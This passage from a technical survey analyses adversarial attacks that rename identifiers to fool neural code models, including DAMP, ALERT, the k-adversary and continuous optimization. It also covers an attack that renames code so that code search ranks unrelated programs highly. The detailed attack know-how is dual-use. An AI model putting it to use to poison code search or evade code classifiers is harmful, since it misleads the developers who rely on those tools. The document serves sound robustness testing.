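In the untargeted test, DAMP changed 42% of GGNN's correct answers, about eleven times as many as the random attack. On GNN-FiLM it changed 16%, less than four times as many as the random attack. Yefet and colleagues say they used ten rounds on GNN-FiLM to bring the success rate close to that on the other models, but 16% is still far below the 42% on GGNN and the 94% on code2vec.

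Three random strings are a weak comparison. By the calculation used for code2vec, the random attack would need at least 14 times as many names (43) to match DAMP on GGNN, and at least four times as many (40) on GNN-FiLM. The true numbers could be much higher. A tester could easily try a few hundred random names per program, so it would be useful to know how close that comes to DAMP's results.

### Why the graph networks resisted better than code2vec

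Yefet and colleagues suggest that the graph networks did better than code2vec because they are deeper and have fewer possible answers and fewer parameters. They didn't test any of these explanations.

The number of possible answers probably accounts for part of the difference. With two to five options instead of code2vec's 200,000, a model that guessed at random would be right 20% to 50% of the time.

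The argument about parameters is less convincing. Yefet and colleagues suggest that code2vec's extra parameters make its loss surface more complex and so easier to exploit. But GNN-FiLM, with about 11.5 million parameters, was more robust than GGNN, which has a seventh as many. Nearly half of code2vec's parameters are the embeddings of its 1.3 million tokens. When Yefet and colleagues trained a version with a vocabulary of only 100,000, the untargeted attack left 2.61% of predictions unchanged, compared with 6.00% with the full vocabulary.

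Depth fits the order of the results, since code2vec is the shallowest of the three models and GNN-FiLM the deepest. Depth might make a model less sensitive to names, or it might only make the gradient a worse guide to which names would fool the model, in which case a better search would find adversarial names. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because DAMP tried one name per gradient on these models.

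The number of possible answers can't explain the gap between GGNN and GNN-FiLM, because the two models had the same task. In GNN-FiLM, each message depends on the receiving node as well as the sender, and Yefet and colleagues think this may protect it against a change at a single node. They also suggest that GNN-FiLM relies more on the program's structure and less on names. One could test the second idea by hiding the names from both models and comparing how much accuracy each loses, as Alon and colleagues did for code2vec.

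The experiments on code2vec and the graph networks also differed in programming language, search width and the rules about which variables DAMP could rename. A lower success rate on GGNN is therefore poor evidence that graph networks in general are safer than code2vec.

### Subwords in transformers

A transformer's tokenizer might split the name `fitsfile` into `fits` and `file`. Each subword has its own position in the input, so if the program uses the name five times, it fills ten positions. Each position has its own gradient, and these gradients can point in different directions because the surrounding code differs.

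The attacker has to add up the gradients from all of a name's occurrences before choosing a replacement. Suppose a one-token name occurs twice, with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-0.8,0.5)$. Replacing it with candidate `p` moves the embedding by $(1,0)$, so the estimate is 1 at the first position and −0.8 at the second, for a total of 0.2. Candidate `q` moves the embedding by $(0.4,0.8)$, which gives 0.4 and 0.08, for a total of 0.48. An attack that used only the first gradient would choose `p`, although `q` is the better renaming.

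Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, apply this kind of sum to transformers used for code search. Such a model turns a query and each program into vectors and ranks the programs by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The attacker picks a query $Q$ and an unrelated program $C$, then renames identifiers in $C$ to raise the similarity. For a subword $t$ in a given identifier and a candidate $t'$, the score is

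$$\text{influence}(t,t')=\big(e(t')-e(t)\big)\cdot\sum_{i\in P_t}\nabla_i\,\text{Sim}(Q,C)$$

where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Similarity takes the place of the loss, and the attacker wants the highest score. The set $P_t$ contains only the positions where $t$ is part of that identifier. If the same subword also occurs in a keyword or in another variable's name, those positions don't count, because the renaming won't change them.

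Wang and colleagues noticed that search models favour programs that share words with the query. They therefore add a second term, which rewards a candidate whose embedding is close to that of some query token $q$:

$$\text{influence}(t,t')+\alpha\max_{q\in Q}\,e(q)\cdot e(t')$$

The attack uses $\alpha = 0.1$, chosen after trying four values. In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the program writes a table to a file. The attack renamed the function `write_fits` to `load_fast` and the variable `hdu_data` to `to_data`, among other changes. This raised the similarity between the query and the program from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, a transformer with 110 million parameters, although the function still writes a table and doesn't load any data.

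Across 10,000 pairs of queries and Python programs, the attack raised the similarity on CodeT5+ for 9,899 pairs, by 0.389 on average. On OASIS, which has 1.5 billion parameters, it raised the similarity for 9,866 pairs, but by only 0.137 on average. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but each gain can be compared with that model's average gap between a right answer and an irrelevant program. The gap is 0.336 on CodeT5+, so a typical attacked program would score higher than a typical right answer. On OASIS it is 0.214, which is more than the average gain. Wang and colleagues think that OASIS's training, which aimed at robustness, may also have helped it resist the attack.

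They also adapted DAMP to code search and ran it on OASIS, where it raised the similarity for 978 of 1,000 pairs, by 0.105 on average. Their own method achieved a somewhat larger increase on a larger sample, but the DAMP result shows that its approach still works on a transformer far larger than the graph networks.

The two terms of the scoring rule contribute about equally. Removing either the gradient or the query term reduced the average gain on CodeT5+ from 0.389 to 0.309. So an attacker who only matched the query's words, which requires the embedding table but no backward pass, would get about four fifths of the effect. Code search is unusual because the query supplies words that work in the attack, while an attacker who wants to change a VarMisuse answer has no such list.

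The damage to search results depends heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues first gave each query its own pool of 500 programs and attacked five of them. CodeT5+ then ranked the right program first for 4% of the queries, down from 64%. In a stricter test, 20 queries shared one pool of 500 programs, with one program attacked for each query. The right program was still in the top five for 90% of the queries, down from 95%, though it often lost first place.

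### Turning subwords back into names

Most of the practical trouble with transformers arises because the attacker scores tokens, while the programming language has rules about names. Many tokens can't be part of an identifier. In CodeT5+, 29,881 of the 32,103 tokens are usable, and in OASIS, 74,194 of the 151,665 are.

Wang and colleagues narrow the choice further to keep the original naming style. A replacement must have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the token it replaces, and tokens that only separate words, such as a lone underscore, are not replaced. This leaves about 15,100 candidates for CodeT5+ and 36,700 for OASIS. Without the style rule, the method changed `hdu_data` to `getToElasticsearchgpu`, which a reviewer would notice. The rule lowered the average gain on CodeT5+ only slightly, from 0.395 to 0.389.

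Consistency is harder than it sounds, because some tokenizers attach neighbouring characters to a name. OASIS's tokenizer can turn one occurrence of `query` into a token that starts with an opening bracket and another into a token that starts with a space. These are separate entries in the vocabulary with separate embeddings. Call them $q_1$ and $q_2$, and call the matching tokens for the new name `number` $n_1$ and $n_2$. The estimate for the renaming is then

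$$\big(e(n_1)-e(q_1)\big)\cdot g_1+\big(e(n_2)-e(q_2)\big)\cdot g_2$$

If the attacker chose the best token at each position separately, the token with the bracket might become `(number` and the other ` total`, and the program would no longer run. Wang and colleagues require the new name to be the same at every occurrence and the characters around it to stay unchanged. If each replacement must be a single token, `number` is available only if the vocabulary contains both `(number` and ` number`.

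Different variables also need different new names. Otherwise, if one token has the highest score for every variable, the attack would give them all the same name and merge them. Wang and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the matching between two sets with the highest total score. Suppose `load` scores 0.9 for variable `a` and 0.8 for variable `b`, while `data` scores 0.7 and 0.2. Giving `load` to `a` leaves `data` for `b`, for a total of 1.1. The algorithm instead gives `data` to `a` and `load` to `b`, for a total of 1.5.

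Wang and colleagues treat an unchanged syntax tree as proof that the program still does the same thing, and they parse the finished code again to confirm that its syntax is valid. These checks can miss errors. If a Python function calls the built-in `len` and the attack renames a local variable in it to `len`, the tree keeps its shape but the call breaks. Renaming a function can also break callers in other files, which still use the old name. A tester should compare each new name with all the names the program uses, including those it imports, and run the program's tests if it has any.

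### When the tokenizer splits the new name differently

The attacker's calculation produces a list of tokens, which must be turned back into program text. The model's tokenizer then splits the renamed program again, and the resulting tokens may differ from the ones the attacker calculated.

Suppose the attack replaces `get` and `file` in `getfile` with `pre` and `load`, producing `preload`. If the vocabulary contains `preload` as a single token, the tokenizer will use that token instead of the pair. The model then receives an embedding that the attacker never scored, and every token after the name moves one position earlier. The renaming may still work, but the attacker estimated its effect using a different input.

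The consequences are worse if the attacker also tests candidates as lists of tokens. The model may give a wrong answer for the list `pre`, `load` but the right answer for the text `preload`. The attacker would then count a success that fails once the program is saved to a file. Joining tokens can also violate the uniqueness rule, because `ab` followed by `c` and `a` followed by `bc` both form `abc`.

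Both problems have the same remedy:

1. Write out the renamed program as text.
2. Run the tokenizer on the whole text, since the split can depend on what stands next to the name.
3. Compare the result with the intended tokens at every occurrence.
4. If they differ, either drop the candidate or keep it and judge it only by running the model on the new tokens.

Keeping the candidate is usually better. An unexpected split makes the estimate unreliable, but the name is still legal and may cause a wrong prediction anyway.

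Wang and colleagues describe parsing the finished code again but not this comparison of tokens. Their attacked programs also raised the similarity on models whose tokenizers split the text differently, so the attack can't have depended entirely on one split. A test that reports success on a single model needs the comparison to provide similar reassurance. Character-level models like GGNN avoid the problem because their characters can't merge.

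### Why deep models need a longer shortlist

In a deep network, the effect of a new embedding passes through every layer, and each layer can make the response less linear as attention weights shift and normalisation rescales the vectors. This makes the name with the highest estimate less likely to be the best one, so the attacker has more reason to run the model on a batch of high-scoring candidates. Running it on every candidate takes too much computation, as *CamoDocs* (2026) points out for an attack on language models that retrieve documents. On CodeT5+, testing every candidate for one subword of one name would take up to 29,881 passes.

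In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well the estimate works in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model, when searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model. For each of a set of prompts from earlier searches, they drew 64 token swaps from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest and tested each of the 64 by running the model. A token near the top of the ranking was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom of the 1,024, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. An attacker who tests a few dozen high-ranked tokens therefore has a fair chance of finding a large improvement, but can't rely on the top-ranked token alone.

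The ranking is still of some use over the whole vocabulary, even though helpful tokens were spread evenly within the top 1,024. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random, more of the helpful ones had good ranks than bad ones. But the gradient missed many useful tokens that the model's own next-word predictions supplied. The ones it ranked worst were mostly punctuation and formatting, which can't be part of a name, so missing them matters less for renaming.

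In the same study, the gradient-guided search did better than a search without gradients on features in the early layers, and slightly worse on features in the last ones. This would happen if the estimate got worse with every layer between the input and the target, but features in later layers may be harder to activate for other reasons. Results also varied between runs, even when they started from the same prompt, with a typical spread of 20% of the highest activation in a reference dataset. It is therefore worth repeating a failed attack with a different random seed or starting name.

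*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought (2026)* reports much closer agreement between estimated and actual effects, but in an easier test. It scales down the internal vector of one token at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and measures how much the probability of the model's answer drops. The first-order prediction was typically within about 10% of the true drop. The test covered eight worked solutions to maths problems and only the quarter of cases with the largest effects. Scaling down a vector moves it along its own direction, whereas replacing a token can move the vector in any direction and does so before the first layer. The result suggests that the model's response to a change at one layer can be close to linear, but it doesn't extend to token replacement.

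Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used a longer shortlist on four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. Their attack goes through randomly chosen positions in a text. At each position, it runs the model on each of the 50 tokens with the highest estimates and keeps the best one only if it raises the loss. Changing 30% of a 128-token text this way involves 38 positions and takes up to 1,900 trial runs. On all six models, the attack disrupted the output more than random tokens at the same positions did.

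This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the gradient. The attack chose the best of 50 tokens by running the model, while the control used one random token without testing it, so some of the attack's advantage must come from the testing. A control that tried 50 random tokens at each position and kept the best would show how much the gradient adds.

By these standards, DAMP's search on the graph networks was very narrow. It may have missed many names that would have worked, since Su and colleagues found that, for text retrievers, the best token was far more often in the gradient's top ten than in first place. GNN-FiLM in particular could have appeared robust partly because DAMP tried only one name per gradient.

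Wang and colleagues don't use a shortlist either. They replace all the identifiers at once, compute new gradients and repeat this five times. They argue that they can choose each replacement independently because different subwords occupy different positions. But the replacements are independent only in the gradient estimate, since a transformer's attention relates every position to every other. The problem shows in their own results, where the average similarity stopped rising after about three rounds and began to fluctuate, so some rounds lowered it. They therefore keep the best of six programs, the original and the five new versions. Going from five rounds to ten added less than 0.02 to the average similarity.

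It would be easy to add a shortlist by running the model on the 20 tokens with the highest influence. In 83% of cases, those 20 included the token that Wang and colleagues' full rule selected. Their attack took about three seconds per program on CodeT5+ and four on OASIS, using one graphics card, so there is time for more trials.

None of these measurements compares the estimate with the true change in a code model's loss when one variable is renamed throughout a program. A tester could make that comparison on their own model by taking 100 programs and trying the 50 names with the highest estimates and 50 random names in each, which takes 10,000 forward passes. If the names that work best are often far down the list, the attack needs a longer shortlist. If the top 50 do no better than the random 50, the gradient isn't helping.

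## Choosing which names to change

The scoring methods so far start from a variable the attacker has already picked. Most functions have several variables, and some names can't change without altering what the program does. The attacker therefore needs a list of eligible names and a way to choose among them.

### Which names are eligible

Local variables are the safest to rename because their declaration and every use lie inside one function. ALERT, the attack from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, renames only local variables that the code snippet defines and initializes.

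Parameters are almost as safe to rename in Java, where callers pass arguments by position. In Python and C#, callers can also pass arguments by name. If a Python program contains the call `resize(width=80)` and the attacker renames `width` only inside `resize`, the call fails.

Fields are riskier to rename because code outside the method may use them. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* lists object fields among the names an attacker can replace without affecting the program, but this holds only if the attacker also changes every reference. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues rename fields in a dataset of single methods, so the field's declaration is usually outside the code they change. A real attacker would have to rename the field in the rest of the class and everywhere else that uses it. Public functions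 raise the same problem, and their callers may belong to projects the attacker can't edit.

Some programs also look up names as text while they run, which is called reflection. Python's `getattr(order, "total")` stops working if the attacker renames the field `total` but not the string. Libraries that save objects as JSON often use field names as keys, so renaming a field can change the files a program writes without causing an error.

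The new name can also clash with an existing one, as in the earlier example with `len`. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) tries to prevent this by using only replacements that don't occur in the target code. This is nearly always enough for a local variable, although in C a header file may define the new name as a macro. It isn't enough for a field, because the class may already have a field with that name that doesn't appear in the method under attack.

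The same name can also refer to two different things. In the Java statement `this.size = size`, the first `size` is a field and the second is usually a parameter. An attack that replaces every token spelled `size` changes both. ALERT avoids this by not renaming variables that share a name with a field. The attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) uses a parser to record each identifier's role and scope, so it can tell them apart.

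Some studies accept changes that alter the program's behavior. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, attacked models that predict the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript. They required only that the correct types stay the same, so they allowed replacing 2 with 7 because both are numbers. Their success rates therefore include changes other than renaming.

### Checking the renamed program

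Changing arbitrary tokens easily produces syntax errors, as *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) points out, so attacks on code usually change only identifiers. A tester can find most of the remaining errors with three checks:

| Check | Errors it finds | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the code | Reserved words and malformed names | Missing declarations, merged variables |
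| Compile the whole project (Java, C#, C) | Missing declarations, duplicate names in one scope, broken callers inside the project | Reflection, callers outside the project |
| Run the tests | Broken keyword arguments, reflection, undefined names in Python | Anything in code that the tests don't run |

For local variables in Java there is a stricter check. If the tester compiles both versions without debugging information, the compiled files should normally be identical, because local names don't survive compilation. (An inner class that uses the variable is an exception.)

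Counting invalid renames as successes inflates the success rate. Suppose an attack changes the model's answer on 500 of 1,000 programs, but 100 of those 500 no longer work. The reported success rate would be 50%, although the attack succeeded with valid names on only 40% of the programs. Dropping the 100 broken programs from the test gives 400 out of 900, or 44%, but this assumes that valid names would have worked as often on those programs as on the rest. It is better to reject invalid names during the search, so that the attack can try the next candidate, and to count a failure if no valid name works.

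Broken programs can also be easier to attack. A rename that merges two variables may introduce a real bug. If a defect detector then changes its answer from "clean" to "defective", it is right, but the study would count the change as a successful attack.

### Ways of picking a site

An attacker can fix the choice of variable in advance, for example by always renaming the first parameter. Yefet and colleagues, who introduced the DAMP attack, describe finding the new name as the most challenging step. Later papers disagree about how DAMP picks the variable. Bielik and Vechev write that it uses gradients to select both the position and the new name, while *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* says it has a principled method only for choosing the new name. The second description fits DAMP's update rules better, because they start from a given variable.

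An attacker can try every variable in turn, which is the most thorough option, or pick one at random, which is quicker but may land on a variable that can't be exploited. If only one of a function's four variables can be exploited, a random pick will miss it three times out of four.

Bielik and Vechev describe scoring each position in the program by adding up the absolute values of the entries in its gradient. The attacker then samples positions in proportion to their scores. For renaming, a better score is the size of the sum of the gradients at all the variable's occurrences. In the earlier example with the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-0.8,0.5)$, the separate sizes add up to 2.3, but the sum of the gradients has a size of 0.7.

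**The best first-order estimate.** A large gradient is useful only if the vocabulary contains a name in the right direction. The attacker can take this into account by scoring each variable $v$ by its most promising replacement:

$$\text{score}(v)=\max_t\,\big(e(t)-e(s_v)\big)\cdot g_v$$

where $s_v$ is the variable's current name and $g_v$ its summed gradient. Suppose `a` has the gradient $(3,0)$ and `b` has $(0,2)$. Two new names are available, which would move either variable's embedding by $(0.2,0.5)$ or $(-0.3,1)$. The best estimate for `a` is 0.6 and the best for `b` is 2, so `b` is the better choice although its gradient is smaller.

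An attacker without gradients can hide a name and measure how much the probability of the correct label drops. ALERT replaces a variable's occurrences one at a time with a marker for an unknown token, then adds up the drops. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes another attack, WIR-Random, which renames all occurrences to "UNK" at once and measures a single drop.

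The two versions can rank variables differently. Suppose a name occurs twice and the model needs only one of the occurrences. Hiding either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so ALERT's score is zero. Hiding both might lower it to 0.5, giving a WIR-Random score of 0.4. Since renaming a variable changes every occurrence, the WIR-Random score is closer to the effect the attacker wants to estimate.

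Both versions measure how much the current name helps the model, not how much a new name could mislead it. DAMP's unused variables weren't in the original program, so they contributed nothing to the original prediction, yet inserting one was usually enough to fool code2vec. An uninformative name like `x` may score close to zero when hidden and still be a good one to change.

ACCENT, another attack that doesn't use gradients, lists candidate names for every variable, runs the model with each one, and picks the variable and name that change the score most. The attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* repeats this kind of search, each time over the variables whose names it hasn't yet settled. Trying names directly measures their actual effect on the score, but only for the names on the list.

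An attack can also choose names by where they occur. Du and colleagues found that substitutions worked best on identifiers in `for` and `if` statements, although the chances of success varied considerably between tasks. Their attack, BeamAttack, groups identifiers by type of statement and tries the most promising groups first. A tester could use the same rule to choose between variables with similar gradient scores.

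### What each method costs

The table is for an example function with four variables, each used five times, and a vocabulary of 10,000 names. The attacker tests ten names at each step and, for a second change, renames another variable in the most damaging program from the first step. The methods that hide names don't compute gradients, so they need another source for the ten names. The count of forward passes includes the run on the original program.

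| Method | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 40,000 forward | 600 million forward |
| Fixed or random variable | 11 forward, 1 backward | 21 forward, 2 backward |
| Every variable in turn | 41 forward, 1 backward | 71 forward, 2 backward |
| Largest gradient | 11 forward, 1 backward | 21 forward, 2 backward |
| Best first-order estimate | 11 forward, 1 backward | 21 forward, 2 backward |
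| Hiding each variable (WIR-Random's ranking) | 15 forward | 25 forward |
| Hiding each occurrence (ALERT's ranking) | 31 forward | 41 forward |

At 1,000 predictions a second, trying every combination takes 40 seconds for one change and about a week for two. Direct trials with the 30 candidates per variable that Du and colleagues gave ACCENT take only 120 predictions for the first change and 90 for the second.

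One backward pass produces the gradients for all four variables, so a white-box attacker can rank them without running the model again. Ranking them by their best first-order estimates means scoring 40,000 combinations of variable and name instead of 10,000, but each score takes only a dot product. An attacker with gradients therefore has little reason to fix the variable in advance or pick it at random. A tester can try every variable in a function this small. Ranking matters more for functions with dozens of variables, and it also helps limit how many names the attack changes.

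Changing one variable at a time can miss two renames that work only together. ALERT therefore runs a genetic algorithm when its step-by-step search fails. The algorithm starts from programs with one renamed variable each, combines their changes and occasionally swaps in a different name. For four variables, the published settings allow 20 rounds of 64 new programs, or up to 1,280 more model runs. On CodeBERT, the genetic algorithm raised the average success rate over three tasks from 34.3% to 39.1% with the same lists of names.

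### The k-adversary

An attacker can combine renaming with other changes that preserve what the program does. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a k-adversary as an attacker who applies the sequence of $k$ transformations that raises the loss most. Three of their eight transformations rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. The other five add dead code, insert a print statement, wrap the code in a try/catch block, replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression, or unroll a loop by one step.

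Most of these transformations need a detail, such as the new name or the text to print. The algorithm first applies the transformations without these details, which produces a program sketch, a program with holes in it. With $k=2$, for example, it might rename the local variable `total` and add a print statement. The sketch then has one hole for the new name, repeated wherever `total` appeared, and another for the text to print.

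The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Record the original program as the worst case so far.
2. Take the next possible sequence of $k$ transformations.
3. Apply it to the original program to produce a sketch.
4. Put a different placeholder token in each hole, run the model forwards and backwards, and average the gradient over all occurrences of each placeholder.
5. Take one gradient step and fill each hole with the highest-scoring token, making sure that no two holes get the same one.
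6. Run the model on the finished program. If its loss is higher than that of the worst case so far, record it as the new worst case.
7. Return to step 2 until no sequences are left, then output the worst case.

The gradient step is DAMP's, with a width and depth of 1, so the search tests only one way of filling each sketch.

Averaging the gradients instead of summing them doesn't change which token scores highest in a given hole. It would matter to an attacker comparing holes, because averaging removes the advantage that summing gives to variables that occur often.

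A second difference from DAMP is that the gradient is computed on a program with placeholders instead of the original names. A normally trained model has probably never seen these placeholders, so their embeddings may be close to random. In that case, the first-order estimate starts from an arbitrary point. Starting from the original name might work better for a renaming.

### Why finding the worst case is hard

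With eight transformations, the number of sequences grows from 8 for $k=1$ to $8^5=32{,}768$ for $k=5$, and each sequence needs its own sketch and gradient.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also prove that finding the worst case is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with input size. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest of these problems.

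The proof uses finite automata, simple machines that read a string letter by letter and move between a fixed set of states. Deciding whether some string takes all the machines in a given set to an accepting state is PSPACE-complete. The proof builds a program with one variable for each machine, which stores that machine's current state. A single transformation takes a letter and updates all the stored states. The loss is 1 if every state is accepting and 0 otherwise. A method that always finds the sequence of transformations with the highest loss would therefore solve the problem about the machines.

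This doesn't show that renaming variables is equally hard. The transformation in the proof changes the values that the program assigns, which renaming never does, and the loss doesn't come from a neural network. The sequences can also take up to $n^m$ steps for $m$ machines with at most $n$ states each, or 10 billion steps for ten machines with ten states each. For renaming, an attacker can check any proposed set of names with one run of the model, which places the problem in the class NP. Problems in NP can still be very hard, but testing every way to change one name in a small function takes only 40,000 trials.

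### Why the k-adversary still picks sites at random

The algorithm searches over kinds of transformation but not over sites. "Rename a local variable" is one transformation, and the software that applies it picks the variable at random while building the sketch, before the model computes any gradient. In a function with four local variables, an attack with $k=1$ tries only one of them.

For $k=5$, Ramakrishnan and colleagues also pick the sequences at random, testing 10 of the 32,768 to save time. With 10 versions of each of 20,000 test programs, filling the holes for code2seq took two hours and evaluating the results took another hour. They argue that more samples would add little. On one seq2seq model they had trained to resist the attack, 10 samples lowered F1 by 8.1 points and 50 samples lowered it by 10.4.

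These figures show that a few more random samples help only slightly, but even 50 sequences are just 0.15% of the total. If a few sequences did far more damage than the rest, random sampling would usually miss them. Training the model against the attack may also have reduced the differences between sequences.

Choosing sites at random also makes it hard to judge which kinds of name are best to change. On a normally trained seq2seq model with an F1 of 37.8, the gradient-based attack lowered F1 by 5.4 points when it renamed a field, 3.0 when it renamed a parameter, and 2.2 when it renamed a local variable. On code2seq, renaming a parameter lowered F1 the most, by 4.7 points, and renaming a field lowered it the least, by 2.0. Each figure comes from one randomly chosen name per program, and methods that use no fields probably pull down the average for fields.

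For small functions, an attacker can try every combination of variables. With four variables, there are four ways to rename one and six ways to rename two. Choosing new names and testing the result for all ten takes 20 forward passes and 10 backward passes. Renaming five of 20 variables gives 15,504 combinations, too many for a large test. In that case, the attacker can rank the variables or optimize the choice directly. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* reports that optimizing the choice makes the attack stronger even without any other improvement.

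### How Bielik and Vechev order positions

Bielik and Vechev describe ranking positions by gradient size, but they didn't use this ranking for the attacks in their experiments. They used what they call greedy search, which is actually random sampling. For each attempt, the method draws a probability from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0.1, 0.4)$ and changes each position with that probability. If several changes are possible at a position, it picks one at random.

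At least 40% of the draws from this distribution are negative. The paper doesn't explain how the method handles them, but those attempts presumably leave the program unchanged unless the method draws again. Each test used 1,000 renaming attempts and another 300 that also changed the program's structure.

Bielik and Vechev combine a random search with a rule that skips positions that can't affect the prediction. In a graph network, these are the positions with no path to the node where the model makes its prediction. Gradients affect this search indirectly. When Bielik and Vechev train their more robust models, they use gradient size to decide which edges to remove from the graph, which leaves the attacker with fewer positions to try.

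Five normally trained models were robust to this attack on between 44.9% and 52.4% of their predictions. Bielik and Vechev made many attempts to get close to the true number of vulnerable predictions. But their search didn't use gradients to choose the positions or the new names, so a guided attack might find more.

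## Choosing names and replacements together by continuous optimization

A gradient score can rank the variables in a function, but it treats each one separately. If the attacker may change five sites, the best name for one can depend on the names at the other four, and there are far too many combinations to try. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant et al., 2021) treats the choice of sites and names as a single optimization problem and solves it approximately with gradient steps.

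### The formulation

For each site $i$, let $P_i$ be the one-hot vector of the token that stands there now. The switch $z_i$ is 1 if the attack changes the site and 0 if it doesn't, and the one-hot vector $u_i$ marks the replacement. The changed program then has

$$P'_i=(1-z_i)P_i+z_iu_i,\qquad \sum_i z_i\le k$$

at site $i$, where $k$ is the largest number of sites the attacker may change. When $z_i=0$, the second term vanishes and the old token stays. When $z_i=1$, the first term vanishes and the replacement takes its place. An untargeted attack looks for the $z$ and $u$ that make the loss $J(P')$ as high as possible. (The paper describes this as minimizing an attack loss and names ordinary cross-entropy as that loss. Minimizing cross-entropy would make the model more accurate, so anyone implementing the attack has to reverse the sign.)

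The paper's example is a two-line function, `b = 0` and `r = b + 5`. It has five sites: the two variables and three places where the attack can insert a print statement. Renaming `b` to `world` and adding `print("set")` at the end changes the predicted function name from "foo" to "delete". With a vocabulary of ten tokens, choosing two sites and a token for each gives 10 × 10² = 1,000 possible programs, while $z$ and $u$ together have only 5 + 5 × 10 = 55 entries. Choosing five of 20 sites with a vocabulary of 10,000 gives about $1.6\times10^{24}$ programs but only 200,020 entries.

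The paper gives $z$ one entry per token and switches on the entries for all of a variable's occurrences together. Its limit on the sum of $z$, if taken literally, would count renaming a variable used nine times as nine changes. But its one-site examples rename a variable everywhere it occurs, so the experiments evidently count each variable once. An implementation can avoid the problem by using one $z_i$ and one $u_i$ per variable. The implementation also has to rule out clashing names and reserved words, which the paper's formulation doesn't do.

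### Letting the switches take values between 0 and 1

A gradient step can't turn a switch from 0 to 1, so Srikant and colleagues use a continuous relaxation. Each $z_i$ may take any value from 0 to 1, and each $u_i$ may spread a total weight of 1 over several names. The model then receives a blend of embeddings at site $i$:

$$x_i=(1-z_i)\,e(s_i)+z_i\sum_t u_{i,t}\,e(t)$$

In the earlier worked example, the current name has the embedding $(0.2,0.1)$, `a` has $(0.6,-0.1)$ and `b` has $(2.0,1.5)$. If $u$ is half `a` and half `b`, the replacement's embedding is $(1.3,0.7)$. With $z=0.5$, the model receives $(0.75,0.4)$. No name has this embedding, but the model can still compute a loss and a gradient from it.

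Let $g_i$ be the gradient with respect to $x_i$, summed over the variable's occurrences. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\Big(\sum_t u_{i,t}\,e(t)-e(s_i)\Big)\cdot g_i,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_{i,t}}=z_i\,e(t)\cdot g_i$$

The gradient for a switch is the first-order estimate for the site's current blend of names. The gradient for a name is DAMP's score for it, multiplied by the switch. If $g_i$ is again $(1,-0.5)$, the gradients are 0.8 for the switch, 0.325 for `a` and 0.625 for `b`.

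These formulas show why the starting point matters. If a site's switch is 0, the gradient for its names is zero, and if its blend is just the current name, the gradient for the switch is zero. An attack that starts with both conditions true at every site never changes the program. The attacker can avoid this by starting with every switch partly on and the weight spread over many names.

The basic method is projected gradient descent, which repeats three steps:

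1. Run the model on the blended program and compute the gradients for $z$ and $u$.
2. Move $z$ and $u$ a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Replace the result with the nearest values that obey the limits.

### Projecting back inside the limits

The third step is necessary because a gradient step can push a switch above 1 or the total above $k$. Suppose the gradient step produces $z=(0.9,0.8,0.3)$ and the attacker may change only one site, so the total of 2 is too high by 1. The nearest valid point is found by subtracting the same amount $\tau$ from every entry and raising any negative result to 0. Subtracting 0.333 from all three entries would remove the excess, but it would make the last entry negative, so that entry is set to 0. The other two sum to 1.7, which is 0.7 too high, so $\tau=0.35$ and the projection is $(0.55,0.45,0)$.

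Dividing all the entries by 2 would also make them sum to 1, but the result, $(0.45,0.4,0.15)$, is further from the starting point, with a squared distance of 0.385 compared with 0.335 for the projection. Projection also switches weak sites off completely, which scaling never does.

For longer vectors, software finds $\tau$ by bisection. It tries the midpoint of an interval, checks whether the total is too high or too low, and keeps the half that contains $\tau$. Twenty halvings of the interval from 0 to 0.9 determine $\tau$ to within a millionth.

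The projections for $z$ and $u$ differ because the switches may add up to less than $k$, while each site's name weights must add up to exactly 1. Proposition 1 in the paper has the two formulas the wrong way round. It gives $z$ the formula that forces a total of 1, and gives each $u_i$ the formula that allows a total of up to $k$. The proof below it states the limits correctly, and they lead to these rules:

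| Variable | Limit | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | Entries from 0 to 1, total at most $k$ | Clip every entry to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is still above $k$, subtract the $\tau>0$ that makes the clipped total equal $k$. |
| $u_i$ | Entries from 0 to 1, total exactly 1 | Subtract the $\lambda$ that makes the total equal 1 after raising negative entries to 0. |

The number $\lambda$ can be negative. If a step produces the weights $(0.7,0.2,-0.1)$, then $\lambda=-0.05$ and the projection is $(0.75,0.25,0)$. For $z$, by contrast, a total below $k$ needs no correction.

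With the printed formulas, the switches would add up to 1 even when $k=5$, and one site could give full weight to five names at once. In the experiments, the attack became much stronger as $k$ increased, so this is probably a misprint rather than a mistake in the code.

### Getting back to a real program

The optimization ends with fractions, and the attacker needs a program. Srikant and colleagues treat the entries as probabilities and draw a program at random. If the attacker flips a separate coin for each switch in $(0.55,0.45,0)$, the results are as follows:

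| Sites changed | Probability |
|---|---|
| First only | 30.25% |
| Second only | 20.25% |
| Both | 24.75% |
| Neither | 24.75% |

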